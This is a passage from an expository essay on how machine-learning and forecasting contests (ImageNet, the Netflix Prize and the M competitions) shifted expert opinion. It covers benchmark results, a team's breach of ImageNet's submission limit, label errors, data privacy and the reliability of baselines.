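LeCun had more reason than anyone to welcome the result, because convolutional networks were largely his invention. He was right about what it would lead to, but the sceptics had the better argument that afternoon. One team's large win on one kind of task was very strong evidence that its program could label photographs like those in the test. The win was much weaker evidence that networks were a better approach to vision in general, since Krizhevsky might have been unusually good at getting them to work.

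SuperVision had also won that year's localisation task, in which a program had to name the main object and draw a box around it, with an error of 34.2%, compared with 50.0% for the runner-up. This suggested that the network was recognising objects and not just typical backgrounds. However, drawing one box is much easier than finding every object in a crowded picture.

Accounts written by the organisers tend to leave out the argument. Russakovsky told Schwarz in 2025 that people "started to believe" in deep learning with the 2012 result. The change probably did only start then, since by Malik's account the evidence was not quite clear for another year or two.

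Companies moved faster. Hinton and his students set up a company with no product so that a larger firm could buy it, and within months Google bought it for $44 million. The purchase is good evidence that Google thought the method promising, but Google didn't need to be convinced that neural networks were better in general. For a company of its size, even a modest chance that they were would have been worth the price.

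### The tests the sceptics asked for

Other groups reproduced the result in the next round. In 2013 nine teams beat SuperVision's 16.4%, and the winner, the start-up Clarifai, reached 11.7% using only the contest's photographs. A Berkeley team rebuilt AlexNet from the published description. Its single network scored 19.2%, and the team released the code.

Researchers took slightly longer to find out whether networks could also detect objects. In the detection task, added to the contest in 2013, a program had to find every example of 200 kinds of object and draw a box around each. To count as correct, a box usually had to overlap the true one by more than half of the area the two covered together. The main score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100% and is higher when a program finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

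The 2013 results would have encouraged a sceptic of neural networks. The University of Amsterdam won with 22.6%, using mostly hand-designed features and a network only to adjust the scores. New York University's network scored 19.4%, Toronto's 11.5% and the University of Illinois's 1.0%.

At about the same time, a Berkeley group that included Malik developed R-CNN, a method that made a network good at detection. R-CNN first picked out regions of the picture that might contain an object, then described each region using a network the group had already trained to label ImageNet photographs. It scored 31.4% on the contest's detection test, though it used the classification photographs as well as the detection ones. It also set a record on PASCAL VOC, the older dataset that vision researchers had long used to judge detection. Malik had asked Hinton for this kind of evidence.

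Google won the 2014 detection contest with 43.9%, using R-CNN with a better network, as Google Research's *Building a deeper understanding of images* explains. The training set had also grown, and Russakovsky and colleagues estimated the effect from the Amsterdam team's results. Training the team's unchanged 2013 program on the larger set raised its score from 22.6% to 26.3%, and the team's improved 2014 method reached 32.0%. More detection data therefore explains only a small part of why the winning score almost doubled from 2013 to 2014.

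In those years, theorists never resolved the worry that training could get stuck. Researchers mostly stopped worrying because the method kept working for different groups on different tasks. This was reasonable, because the sceptics had wanted to know whether networks were reliable, and many successes by different groups are evidence of that even without a proof.

### How many teams switched

The official results describe most entries, so it is possible to count how many teams used deep networks.

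| Year | Teams in the main task | Lowest top-5 error | Teams using deep networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2% | 0 |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8% | 0 |
| 2012 | 6 | 16.4% | 1 |
| 2013 | 18 | 11.7% | at least 13 |
| 2014 | 22 | 6.7% | at least 18 |

The errors are for programs that used only the contest's own training photographs. The last two counts are minimums because some entries have descriptions too vague to classify. Counting entries instead of teams gives a similar result, with 2 of 16 in 2012 and about 40 of 59 in 2013.

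The share of teams using neural networks rose from one in six to about three in four within a year, but most of the teams using them in 2013 had not publicly changed their minds. Of those 13 teams, only Oxford's had entered the main task in 2012. Some of the others had believed in networks all along. For example, LeCun was on New York University's team, and Clarifai's founder had studied under Hinton.

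The five teams that lost to SuperVision are more informative because they had all relied on hand-designed features. Two of them, both with members from Xerox's European research centre, did not enter in 2013 or 2014. The other three returned. Oxford tried a network alongside its own alternative in 2013 and came second with networks alone in 2014. Amsterdam added a network to its detection program in 2013 and described its 2014 detection entries as deep learning. The Tokyo group, the runner-up of 2012, kept its old approach in 2013, scored 24.4%, and then combined it with a network. All three returning teams had therefore adopted networks within two years, but none had given up its older methods after the first year.

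Three teams are a small sample, and like the protein teams, they may have switched partly to place well. Citation records cover far more researchers than a contest does, so they are a better guide to how fast the whole field changed.

### Whether the trend broke

The 2012 result may have been a sudden advance, or it may only have looked sudden because experts had ignored earlier progress. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of technological change, compares AlexNet with the trend of the previous two rounds. AlexNet was about three years ahead of that trend if the error falls by the same number of points each year, about four if it falls by the same percentage each year, and about six if the reciprocal of the error (1 divided by the error) rises by the same amount each year.

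The lowest error in the ImageNet contest fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011. Another drop of that size would have brought it to 23.4% in 2012. AlexNet's error that year was 16.4%, which is 7 points below that, or about three more years of progress at 2.4 points a year.

AI Impacts reserves the term "discontinuity" mainly for jumps of more than ten years, and AlexNet falls well short of that. But the exact number of years is unreliable, because the trend is based on the difference between only two scores. If the usual rate had been 1.2 points a year, AlexNet's result would have been almost seven years ahead. The organisers also changed the test, replacing 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and 90 more in 2012 to make room for extra dog breeds.

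A better answer comes from the later rounds, whose results nobody in Florence could have known. The lowest error fell from the previous year's level by about 9% in 2011, 36% in 2012, 28% in 2013 and 43% in 2014. If progress had returned to its old rate after AlexNet, the lowest error in 2014 would have been about 14%, but it was 6.7%. The 2012 jump was therefore less important than the faster progress that began with it. An expert who accepted AlexNet's score but expected the old pace to resume would still have been badly surprised by the 2014 result.

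Opinion had also lagged behind the results, at least a little. Hinton's group had obtained surprisingly good results in speech recognition in 2009. In 2011 a team from IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, had used convolutional networks to win a contest in recognising German traffic signs, with fewer errors than the people who took the same test. But there were only 43 kinds of sign, all designed to be easy to recognise. Vision researchers considered the standard small datasets toys, with some justification, because LeCun and others had tried networks on larger and more complicated images after their success with cheques, and the results had been poor.

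I don't think the sceptics of 2011 were unreasonable, and the timing suggests that they could not have been wrong for long. In 2006, Nvidia released the software that let researchers use its graphics chips for general computing, and Li's team published ImageNet in 2009. Nobody could have run the decisive test much earlier without a large labelled dataset. ImageNet's photographs therefore helped to create the advance as well as reveal it.

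### Better than one person

By 2014 programs were so accurate that the organisers wanted to compare them with people. They built a web page that showed a test photograph beside a list of the 1,000 categories, with 13 sample pictures for each, and asked the user to choose five categories. Untrained people did very badly, mainly because they did not know which categories existed, so the organisers used two people who had practised.

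| | Practice photographs | Test photographs | Person's top-5 error | GoogLeNet's error on the same photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Second annotator | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |

The first annotator beat GoogLeNet, Google's winning program of 2014, and the second lost to it by a wide margin, so a claim about human performance depends heavily on which person is tested. Russakovsky and colleagues acknowledged this, and predicted that people would soon need considerable effort, expertise and time to beat the best programs.

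They were right within months. In February 2015 *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft, reported an error of 4.94% and described it as surpassing human-level performance. The human level was the first annotator's error of 5.1%, measured on only 1,500 photographs. That person's true error could easily have been anywhere between about 4.0% and 6.2%, so a difference of less than 0.2 points could not show who was better. The two annotators also tended to make different mistakes. Of the 204 photographs they both labelled, 2.4% were missed by both, while GoogLeNet missed 4.9%.

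Beating a person on this test was partly a matter of knowing dog breeds and remembering a long list of categories. About 37% of the first annotator's errors involved telling apart similar animals, such as the 120 breeds of dog, and another 24% came from not realising that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet made few errors of either kind. Many of its errors involved photographs with colour filters, or small or thin objects, such as a pair of sunglasses on a standing person. None of the annotator's errors involved small or thin objects. The Microsoft team warned that its result did not mean that machines saw better than people in general, but the headline got much more attention than the warning.

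Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues made a more careful comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). They trained five people and accepted any label that correctly described the photograph. About five years after the first claims, only the newest programs of 2020 were as accurate as the best of the five. On photographs of objects, excluding animals, that person was still about 4 percentage points ahead.

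The organisers were less accurate about how long the contest would last. In 2014 they called the datasets "far from saturated", because some categories remained difficult. On the hardest category, even the best entry was right only 59% of the time. By 2017 the winning error was between 2% and 3%, and they ended the contest. Some categories may still have been hard, but the average error was too close to zero to separate the leading programs usefully.

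### Two hundred submissions

Between contests, teams could send results to the scoring server no more than twice a week. In May 2015 the organisers discovered that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had got around this rule. According to the notice from ImageNet (2015), the team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, including more than 40 times in five days. The limit would have allowed about 48 submissions over the whole period.

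Extra submissions let a team enter many nearly identical programs and report the one that happens to score best. They also let the team use the scores to decide what to work on next, which gradually fits its methods to the test photographs.

The first advantage is easy to estimate. For a program with an error of about 4.6%, chance moves the score on 100,000 photographs by roughly 0.07 points. If a team submitted 200 equally good programs whose scores varied independently, the best score would overstate that program's accuracy by about 0.18 points. The real gain would be smaller, because similar programs tend to get the same photographs right. Baidu had reported an error of 4.58%, against 4.82% for Google. So the breach could have produced much of Baidu's lead, but it could not have much changed anyone's view of how far image recognition had come, because Microsoft and Google had reached almost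 the same accuracy.

*A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, by dswalter, recounts that the team first argued in its defence that the limit applied to each of its five authors, which would have allowed about 260 submissions. No other team seems to have read the rule that way. The organisers asked Baidu not to submit anything for 12 months, and the team apologised. Stephen Chen of the *South China Morning Post* reported that Baidu then dismissed a team leader after finding that the leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit.

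A ranking makes small differences look important, and the Baidu team evidently thought a fraction of a point was worth the risk. The organisers caught the breach because every submission went through their server. But the labels for the 50,000 validation photographs were public, and nobody counted how often researchers tested their programs on them. Many papers reported their results on these photographs.

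### Wrong labels and new photographs

Some of the labels were also wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs and found five errors, or 0.3%. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated an error rate of about 6% for the validation photographs in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used a program to find suspicious labels and asked people to check them. Their figure is higher partly because they also counted photographs that deserved more than one label. Neither figure casts doubt on AlexNet's lead of almost 10 points, because wrong labels hurt every entrant. Wrong labels matter much more once the best programs differ by a few tenths of a point. A program can then gain by learning the labellers' habits, such as which of two objects they tended to name.

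By the late 2010s researchers had been tuning programs on the same photographs for years, and it seemed quite possible that much of the progress was overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing programs on them. The accuracy of the programs' first guesses fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which the researchers equated with about five years of progress.

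However, the programs stayed in nearly the same order. If overfitting had produced the gains, the newer programs should have lost some of their advantage on photographs that nobody had tuned for. Instead, a gain in accuracy on the old photographs usually came with a slightly larger gain on the new ones. Reused test sets are more reliable than statisticians would expect, and experiments on contests have since explored why. ImageNet was mostly right about which methods were better, but its accuracy figures were too high to be taken literally.

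The reason accuracy fell is still not entirely clear. Recht and colleagues thought the new photographs were slightly harder. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop to a subtle error in how the new set was matched to the old one, leaving only about 3.6 of the nearly 12 points unexplained. But the people in Shankar and colleagues' study did equally well on both sets, while every program did worse on the new one, so any added difficulty seems to have affected only the programs.

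Both sets consist of photographs that people had posted online, so neither can show how well a program would do with a different kind of picture. *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) examined this by adapting networks trained on ImageNet, with accuracies from 57% to 83%, to six practical tasks, including identifying animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. On several of the tasks, the networks with higher ImageNet scores were not consistently better. The sceptics in Florence had asked whether success on ImageNet would carry over to other tasks. The gains from replacing hand-designed features with networks clearly did, but whether the later, smaller gains carried over depended on the task.

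## A prize for one accuracy target: the Netflix Prize

Netflix, unlike ImageNet's organisers, decided in advance what result would end its contest. In 2006 the company rented DVDs by post, and its program Cinematch predicted how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give a film. Netflix offered $1 million for predictions with an error at least 10% lower than Cinematch's.

One reason Netflix asked outsiders for help was that its small team would have needed a long time to test the many published alternatives to Cinematch on its own data, which held about a billion ratings. Researchers had tested those alternatives on only a few million (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009, *The Million Dollar Programming Prize*).

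### The task and the score

Netflix released 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films between 1998 and 2005. It withheld another 2.8 million of the most recent ratings for entrants to predict. These figures come from *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012). A table with a row for every customer and a column for every film would have 8.5 billion cells, almost 99% of them empty.

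Netflix scored the predictions by root mean square error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √(sum of the squared errors ÷ number of predictions)

Here is the calculation for three invented ratings.

| Film | Predicted | Actual | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The squared errors add up to 4.25. Dividing by three gives 1.42, and the square root of that is 1.19. The plain average of the three errors is 0.83. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so film C alone contributes 94% of the squared total. A program should therefore avoid extreme predictions unless it is fairly sure of them.

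Predicting each film's average rating for every user gives an RMSE of about 1.05. Cinematch's RMSE was 0.9525, which put the target at 0.8572. Netflix was therefore asking entrants to improve on Cinematch by about as much as Cinematch had improved on the film averages.

Netflix randomly split the withheld ratings into two halves and did not tell entrants which ratings were in which half. Teams could submit predictions once a day. A public leaderboard showed their error on one half, the quiz set, but Netflix awarded the prize based on the other half, the test set, and kept those scores secret. A team that tuned its program to the leaderboard would gain little on the test set. Cinematch's error was slightly lower on the quiz set than on the test set, at 0.9514, so the quiz-set target was 0.8563. Accounts of the contest often mix the two sets of figures.

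### Fast gains from matrix factorization

The contest opened on 2 October 2006. A week later it had 8,152 teams, according to an editor's note on the announcement, Bennett (2006), *Netflix $1 million prize for improving accuracy of movie recommendations*. Netflix (2009) reported more than 40,000 by the end, though one entrant counted only 5,169 that were competing.

That entrant was Joseph Sill, who had left a hedge fund job. Sill (2010), in *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, recalls that the biggest early breakthrough came from a programmer named Brandyn Webb. Webb, using the alias Simon Funk, suddenly appeared in fourth place and then described his method, matrix factorization, on his website. One of his early scores was 0.8914, which was 6.3% better than Cinematch.

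In matrix factorization, every film has a short list of numbers, and every customer has a list of the same length. Each position in the lists corresponds to a trait. The film's number measures how much of the trait the film has, and the customer's number measures how much the customer likes it. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, give a prediction rule that can be written as

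predicted rating = overall average + film's adjustment + customer's adjustment + (f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + fₖcₖ)

where the f's are the film's numbers and the c's are the customer's. Suppose the overall average is 3.6 stars, the film usually gets 0.4 more than that, and the customer usually gives 0.2 less. The film has 0.8 for seriousness and −0.5 for action, and the customer has 0.5 and −0.4. The two products are 0.4 and 0.2, so the prediction is 3.6 + 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 4.4 stars.

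Nobody specifies the traits in advance. The program starts with arbitrary numbers for each film and customer, predicts a known rating, and adjusts that film's and customer's numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for every rating, going through the whole collection many times. Sometimes the resulting traits make sense. Sill found one with teen comedies at one end and *Citizen Kane* at the other.

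With 100 traits, the program has to choose about 50 million numbers on the basis of 100 million ratings, so it could easily fit accidents in the data. To prevent this, it minimises

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of the squares of all the numbers

where λ sets the penalty for large numbers. The penalty keeps predictions close to the averages for customers who have rated only a few films.

Teams soon extended the method to account for when a customer had rated a film and which films the customer had chosen to rate, regardless of the rating. In October 2007 BellKor, a team of three researchers at AT&T Labs, won the first $50,000 progress prize with an improvement of 8.43%, just ahead of a rival's 8.38%.

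| Year | Leading entry | Error on the quiz set | Improvement on Cinematch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Cinematch | 0.9514 | none |
| 2007 | BellKor | 0.8712 | 8.43% |
| 2008 | BellKor in BigChaos | 0.8616 | 9.44% |
| 2009 | BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos | 0.8554 | 10.09% |

More than four fifths of the improvement came in the first year.

### Blending and the finish

BellKor's entry of 2007 was a blend, a weighted combination of 107 sets of predictions. Blending works because different programs make partly different errors, some of which cancel. If two programs both have an RMSE of E, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

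RMSE of their average = E × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won* quotes figures that Netflix later published for two of BellKor's methods. Matrix factorization alone had an error of 0.8914, and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a kind of neural network, had 0.8990. A blend of the two had 0.88. The formula gives about that result if their errors had a correlation of 0.93, so blending helped even though the two methods usually made similar errors.

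The gains shrank quickly as a blend grew. *Bellkor algorithm overview* (2008) quotes the team's figures, which show an improvement of about 7.6% from three sets of predictions and 8% from 11. The other 96 sets added less than half a percentage point, but that mattered because the winning margin for the 2007 prize was a twentieth of a point.

A program's own accuracy matters less in a blend than how much it improves the combined prediction. From late 2008, Töscher, Jahrer and Bell trained each new program until the blend stopped improving, even if the program itself was getting less accurate (*The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, 2009). One of Sill's favourite programs used only the day of the week, because customers gave lower ratings on Mondays. It predicted ratings very badly on its own but could still improve a blend.

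For the same reason, teams gained by merging. Netflix's rules (2006) let one person belong to several teams. One alliance, the Grand Prize Team, offered newcomers two thirds of any winnings, divided according to how much each had lowered the alliance's error. Lowering it by 0.0001 was worth about $7,000. Sill had been unable to reach the top 40 alone, but his blending method lowered the alliance's error by more than 0.0010.

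BellKor merged with an Austrian team in 2008 and a Canadian one in 2009. Once the combined team passed a 10% improvement on the quiz set, all teams had 30 days to submit final entries. Koren says in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (2009) that the team spent that time looking for better ways to blend its programs' predictions, since a new program was unlikely to make a difference. It submitted its last entry on 26 July 2009, 24 minutes before the deadline. The Ensemble, a merger of many rival teams, submitted an entry 20 minutes later.

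| | Quiz set | Test set | Test set, four decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos | 0.8554 | 0.856704 | 0.8567 |
| The Ensemble | 0.8553 | 0.856714 | 0.8567 |

The Ensemble was ahead on the public leaderboard, but the two teams tied on the test set at 10.06% better than Cinematch because the rules counted only four decimal places. The earlier submission won. The unrounded gap was 0.00001 stars. If the two teams' predictions typically differed by 0.05 stars, chance alone would move the gap by about 0.00004 stars, so the result is no evidence that either team's program was better.

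The hidden test set also settled a doubt about whether blending many predictions would lead to overfitting. In *BellKor ensemble for recommendations* (2007), a blogger felt "a little queasy" about the 107-part blend, which seemed likely to overfit and hard to apply to other problems. The winners later blended about 800 sets of predictions, partly on the basis of leaderboard scores. They too worried about overfitting and were not sure they had really passed 10%. Their improvement on the test set was only 0.03 percentage points smaller than on the quiz set.

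### What researchers came to believe

Before the contest, the usual way to recommend films was the nearest-neighbour method. To predict a customer's rating of a film, a program finds other films that tend to get similar ratings from the same people, then averages the customer's ratings of those. Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, write that such methods "used to dominate the field" and that matrix factorization became a first choice. They had reason to favour matrix factorization, having won the prize largely with it, but Sill, who competed against them, also describes it as the leading technique among entrants.

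The change was quick. Several groups presented their own versions at a workshop in 2007, within a year of Webb's post (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019, *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*). Researchers had been applying similar mathematics to recommendations since at least 2000, but the public datasets were small. The contest gave them far more data and a common score, and it gave thousands of teams a reason to look for something better. Their failure to find a better single method is stronger evidence for matrix factorization than any one team's success with it.

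Even so, the best single program reached only about 7.9%. The contest supported the beliefs that matrix factorization was the best single method and that a blend would beat it. Blending also won both parts of a music-rating contest in 2011, as the winners describe in *A Linear Ensemble of Individual and Blended Models for Music Rating Prediction*.

Koren thought the simple adjustments for customers who rated generously and films that were well liked were probably at least as important as the clever modelling, although researchers mostly wrote about the modelling.

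Feuerverger and colleagues wrote their review for statisticians because computer scientists had done much of the earlier work. They argued that the contest was fundamentally a problem of statistical modelling. One review can't show how many other statisticians agreed, though Robert Bell of the winning team was a statistician.

### What Netflix used

Netflix never used the final blend that won the $1 million prize, but it did use the two best methods from BellKor's 2007 progress prize entry, matrix factorization and the restricted Boltzmann machine. Its engineers adapted them to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and to take in new ratings as customers added them. Both were still in use in 2012. Together they were about 7.5% better than Cinematch, roughly three quarters of the improvement that won the prize.

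Netflix also tested some of the later methods. In the passage Techdirt quotes, the company says the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" needed to put them into service. The 2007 blogger was wrong about overfitting but right that a huge blend would be hard to use. The contest scored only prediction error, so teams had no reason to make their methods easy to use.

Netflix's business also changed when it began streaming films in 2007, a few months into the contest. People who ordered DVDs chose carefully, days ahead, and a star rating was often all Netflix learned afterwards. With streaming, customers wanted something to watch immediately and could try several films in an evening, and Netflix had a record of which ones they finished. For most of its three years, the contest therefore measured progress at predicting star ratings while those predictions were becoming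 less important to Netflix.

### Lower error and better recommendations

The contest showed convincingly that programs could predict ratings with 10% less error. This doesn't establish that customers got better recommendations, because those depend on the order in which a program ranks films.

Suppose a customer would give film A five stars and film B four. One program predicts 4.4 for A and 4.5 for B. Its RMSE is only 0.55, but it recommends the wrong film. Another program predicts 3.5 for A and 2.5 for B. It recommends the right film despite a much worse RMSE of 1.5.

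Koren describes a program he built that used only general tendencies, such as how generously a customer rated films, how popular a film was at the time and how many films the customer had rated that day. It had no information about which kinds of film suited which customer, so, as he points out, it could not make personal recommendations. Yet its error was 0.9278, about 2.5% lower than Cinematch's, which was a quarter of the improvement Netflix had asked for. Modelling these general effects was still useful for learning people's tastes, because removing the effects from the ratings made those tastes easier to learn from what remained.

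The contest also tested programs only on films that customers had rated, and customers don't pick films to rate at random. A recommender has to judge thousands of films that the customer has never rated, and the contest could not measure how well a program did that.

Lower error may still have helped customers. Netflix adopted two of the methods, so it presumably expected some benefit, but the contest did not measure any.

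Some of the winners soon looked beyond ratings. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, worked on making recommendations from what people buy, watch and browse. Other researchers began training programs to rank films instead of predicting stars. By 2012, according to Engadget's *Netflix goes 'beyond five stars' in a more detailed explanation of recommendations*, Netflix treated predicted ratings as one input among several, and the combination improved its rankings by more than 200% over a baseline. The company later dropped the five-star scale, as it announced in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*. Netflix now says its recommender considers factors including the time of day, the customer's device and how long they watched a title.

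### The second contest that never ran

On the day it awarded the prize, Netflix announced another $1 million contest, this time about customers who rarely or never rate films. It had no accuracy target. Netflix would pay $500,000 to the team leading after six months and the other $500,000 to the team leading after 18 months. It planned to release customers' ages, genders and ZIP codes, along with the films they had chosen, and said nobody could connect the data with a particular person.

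For the first contest, Netflix replaced customers' names with numbers and altered some of the ratings and dates. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that customers could still be identified. They compared the data with ratings that people had posted publicly on the Internet Movie Database and picked out the Netflix records of known users.

The method works because hardly any two people have rated the same set of films. The average film in the data had ratings from about 5,650 customers, or 1.2% of the total. If customers chose films independently, the chance that anyone else had also rated four particular films of average popularity would be about 1%. Real tastes overlap, so four films would often not be enough to identify someone, but a snoop who also knows roughly when the person rated the films, and how highly, can narrow the search a great deal. Anyone who found the right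 record could then see all of that person's other ratings.

Feuerverger and colleagues report that Netflix cancelled the second contest because it feared legal consequences. The ages and ZIP codes in the new data would have made people even easier to identify. CASP and ImageNet had no comparable problem, since protein data contain no personal information and ImageNet's photographs were already online. A company that wants to test programs on data about its customers' behaviour could run the entrants' code on its own computers instead of releasing the data, though fewer people might then take part.

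### Comparisons without a referee

After 2009, recommendation researchers kept publishing improvements, but they mostly chose their own data and ran the competing methods themselves. Rendle and colleagues tested how reliable these results were using MovieLens 10M, a public collection of about 10 million film ratings on which researchers had reported steady progress for five years.

The new methods in those papers all beat older ones, known as baselines, by a wide margin. Rendle and colleagues ran the baselines again with more careful settings. One version of matrix factorization, which earlier papers had given an error of 0.8197, now scored 0.7633, marginally better than the best new method's 0.7634. When they added the dates and the record of which films people had rated, as Netflix contestants had done ten years earlier, the error fell to 0.7485. Five years of papers had therefore given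 researchers little reason to think the new methods were better. The rerun does not prove that the old ones are better either, because the new methods might also improve with better settings.

The same study found that the conclusions of the Netflix Prize had held up well, since the methods that did best in the contest also did best on MovieLens. Koren, one of the winners, had a stake in that finding, but the MovieLens data are public, so anyone can repeat the test.

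Setting up a method properly had been hard during the contest too. Reported errors for plain matrix factorization on the quiz set fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985 as teams learned to use it, a larger gain than the leaders made in the whole second year. A researcher who compared a new method with the 0.9094 result could have claimed a year's progress even if the new method was no better than well-tuned matrix factorization. Contestants corrected such mistakes because any reduction in error counted, whereas researchers get little credit in a paper for making a rival's old method work better.

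Neural networks have had the same trouble. After their success with images and language, researchers applied them widely to recommendations. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences for choosing a short list of items for each user, and reproduced the results of only seven. Carefully tuned simple methods often beat six of the seven, and on one dataset the best strategy was to recommend the most popular items to everyone. A larger study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and Cremonesi, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

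These researchers had believed in neural networks partly because of contests in other fields, but their own field had no contest to test that belief. In 2017 the survey *Deep Learning based Recommender System* asked why recommendation had no equivalent of ImageNet, and called for a hidden test set with predictions submitted through a website, as Netflix had run until 2009.

Nearest-neighbour methods were among the simple methods that did well in the later studies. The Netflix Prize had made them look outdated, but it tested how well they predicted star ratings, while the later studies tested how well they chose a short list of items. The studies do not show that nearest-neighbour methods choose short lists better than matrix factorization does. But anyone who dropped them from ranking research because of the contest relied on a result about a different problem.

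## Contests that moved expert opinion slowly or not at all

People remember the four famous contests because success followed, so it is useful to compare them with contests that changed fewer minds. The best documented of these are the Makridakis, or M, competitions in forecasting, whose history goes back to the 1970s. Expert opinion in forecasting shifted twice, in opposite directions and mostly slowly.

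The task is to predict the next values of a time series, which is a list of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as a company's monthly sales.

### The quarrel of 1979

In the mid-1970s most academics thought the Box–Jenkins method was the most accurate way to forecast a time series. An analyst studies each series and picks a suitable equation from a large family called ARIMA models, which predict the next value from recent values and recent errors. Spyros Makridakis taught forecasting at INSEAD, a business school in France. In *Spyros Makridakis*, an interview with Fildes and Nikolopoulos (2006), he recalls an executive who used a simpler method because he could not explain Box–Jenkins to his boss. Makridakis decided to find out how much accuracy such companies were losing by using simpler methods.

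Makridakis and Hibon (1979), in *Accuracy of Forecasting*, compared methods on 111 real series. One of the simplest was exponential smoothing:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (actual value − old forecast)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If the forecast was 100, the actual value was 110 and α is 0.3, the next forecast is 103. This rule was 2.61% more accurate than Box–Jenkins, according to Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020), in *The M4 competition*. Even a "naive" forecast, which repeats the last value after adjusting for the season, was 1.4% more accurate.

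Makridakis says an American journal rejected the work because the results made no sense to its reviewers. The Royal Statistical Society published it with its members' comments, so there is evidence of the hostility besides his memory. Hyndman quotes several of these comments in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*. Chris Chatfield found it "hard to believe" that Box–Jenkins, properly applied, could lose to so many simple methods, and suspected that the analysts lacked skill. Maurice Priestley said that accuracy depended on identifying the model that a series follows.

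Chatfield's objection was rude but reasonable. Makridakis and Hibon had run every method themselves, and a complicated method is easier to get wrong. A 1974 comparison of 106 series had favoured Box–Jenkins. A statistician who knew both studies had reason to trust Box–Jenkins less, but not yet to give it up.

The mathematical objection was weaker. Exponential smoothing is a special case of an ARIMA model, so many theorists thought it could not beat the whole family. They "furiously objected" to the finding, according to Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, in *Statistical and machine learning forecasting methods*. But the theorists' argument applies to fitting past values, not to predicting new ones. For models of this kind, a standard approximation is

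expected squared error = σ² × (1 + k/n)

where n is the number of past values, k is how many quantities the analyst estimates from them, and σ² is the error that would remain if those quantities were known exactly. With 40 past values, estimating one quantity adds 2.5% to the error and estimating four adds 10%. The more complicated model has to reduce σ² by about 7% just to break even, and many business series contain no pattern strong enough for that.

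### Three contests to answer the critics

Makridakis responded to the charge of incompetence by letting specialists make the forecasts. The first M competition, M1, used 1,001 series, and its results appeared in 1982. Simple methods again did about as well as complicated ones. Makridakis recalls that the statistician who ran Box–Jenkins admitted it was no better than exponential smoothing. Averaging several methods' forecasts usually beat the individual methods, and the ranking of methods depended on the measure of accuracy.

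For *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, Armstrong and Lusk (1983) invited 14 outside experts to respond, and seven did. Five of the seven people who filled in a rating form called the competition paper "extremely important" to other researchers, but two of the seven were Armstrong and Lusk. Paul Newbold, co-author of the 1974 comparison, titled his comment "The Competition to End all Competitions" and hoped there would be no more. He objected that 22 of the 24 approaches ran without any human judgment, whereas real forecasters think about what they are predicting. Another commentator, Robert McLaughlin, removed seasonal patterns from 68 monthly series and found that only six of 15 methods then beat the naive forecast, evidently because the series contained little else that a more sophisticated method could use.

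The second competition, M2, answered objections like Newbold's by having forecasters work in real time and letting them ask the companies for information, but the result was the same. The result of the third, M3, was less clear than its organisers claimed. Its most accurate method, Theta, looked complicated until Hyndman and a colleague showed in 2003 that it amounted to averaging a straight-line trend with a form of exponential smoothing. However, a commercial program that did almost as well was complicated.

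| Contest | Results published | Series | Most important result | Recorded opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 1979 | 111 | Simple methods slightly ahead of Box–Jenkins | Statisticians blame the analysts |
| M1 | 1982 | 1,001 | Simple methods about as good | Reviewers in 1983 call it important but disagree about its meaning |
| M2 | 1993 | Fewer than 30 | Same, even with inside information | Theorists have taken little notice by 1995 |
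| M3 | 2000 | 3,003 | Theta most accurate | Forecasters have voted M1 their favourite paper by 2006 |
| M4 | 2018 | 100,000 | A hybrid of smoothing and a neural network wins | Leading forecasters drop the rule that simple is as good |
| M5 | 2020 | 42,840 | Pure machine learning wins easily | Experts in 2021 mostly credit the dataset |

### Who changed their minds

Hyndman writes that M1 profoundly affected forecasting research by turning attention from the mathematical properties of models to their accuracy. Forecasters voted M1 the best paper of the previous 25 years, which is consistent with his view. But the voters were not a neutral sample, because Makridakis had been the founding chief editor of the field's two main journals, and people who disliked his approach had less reason to join.

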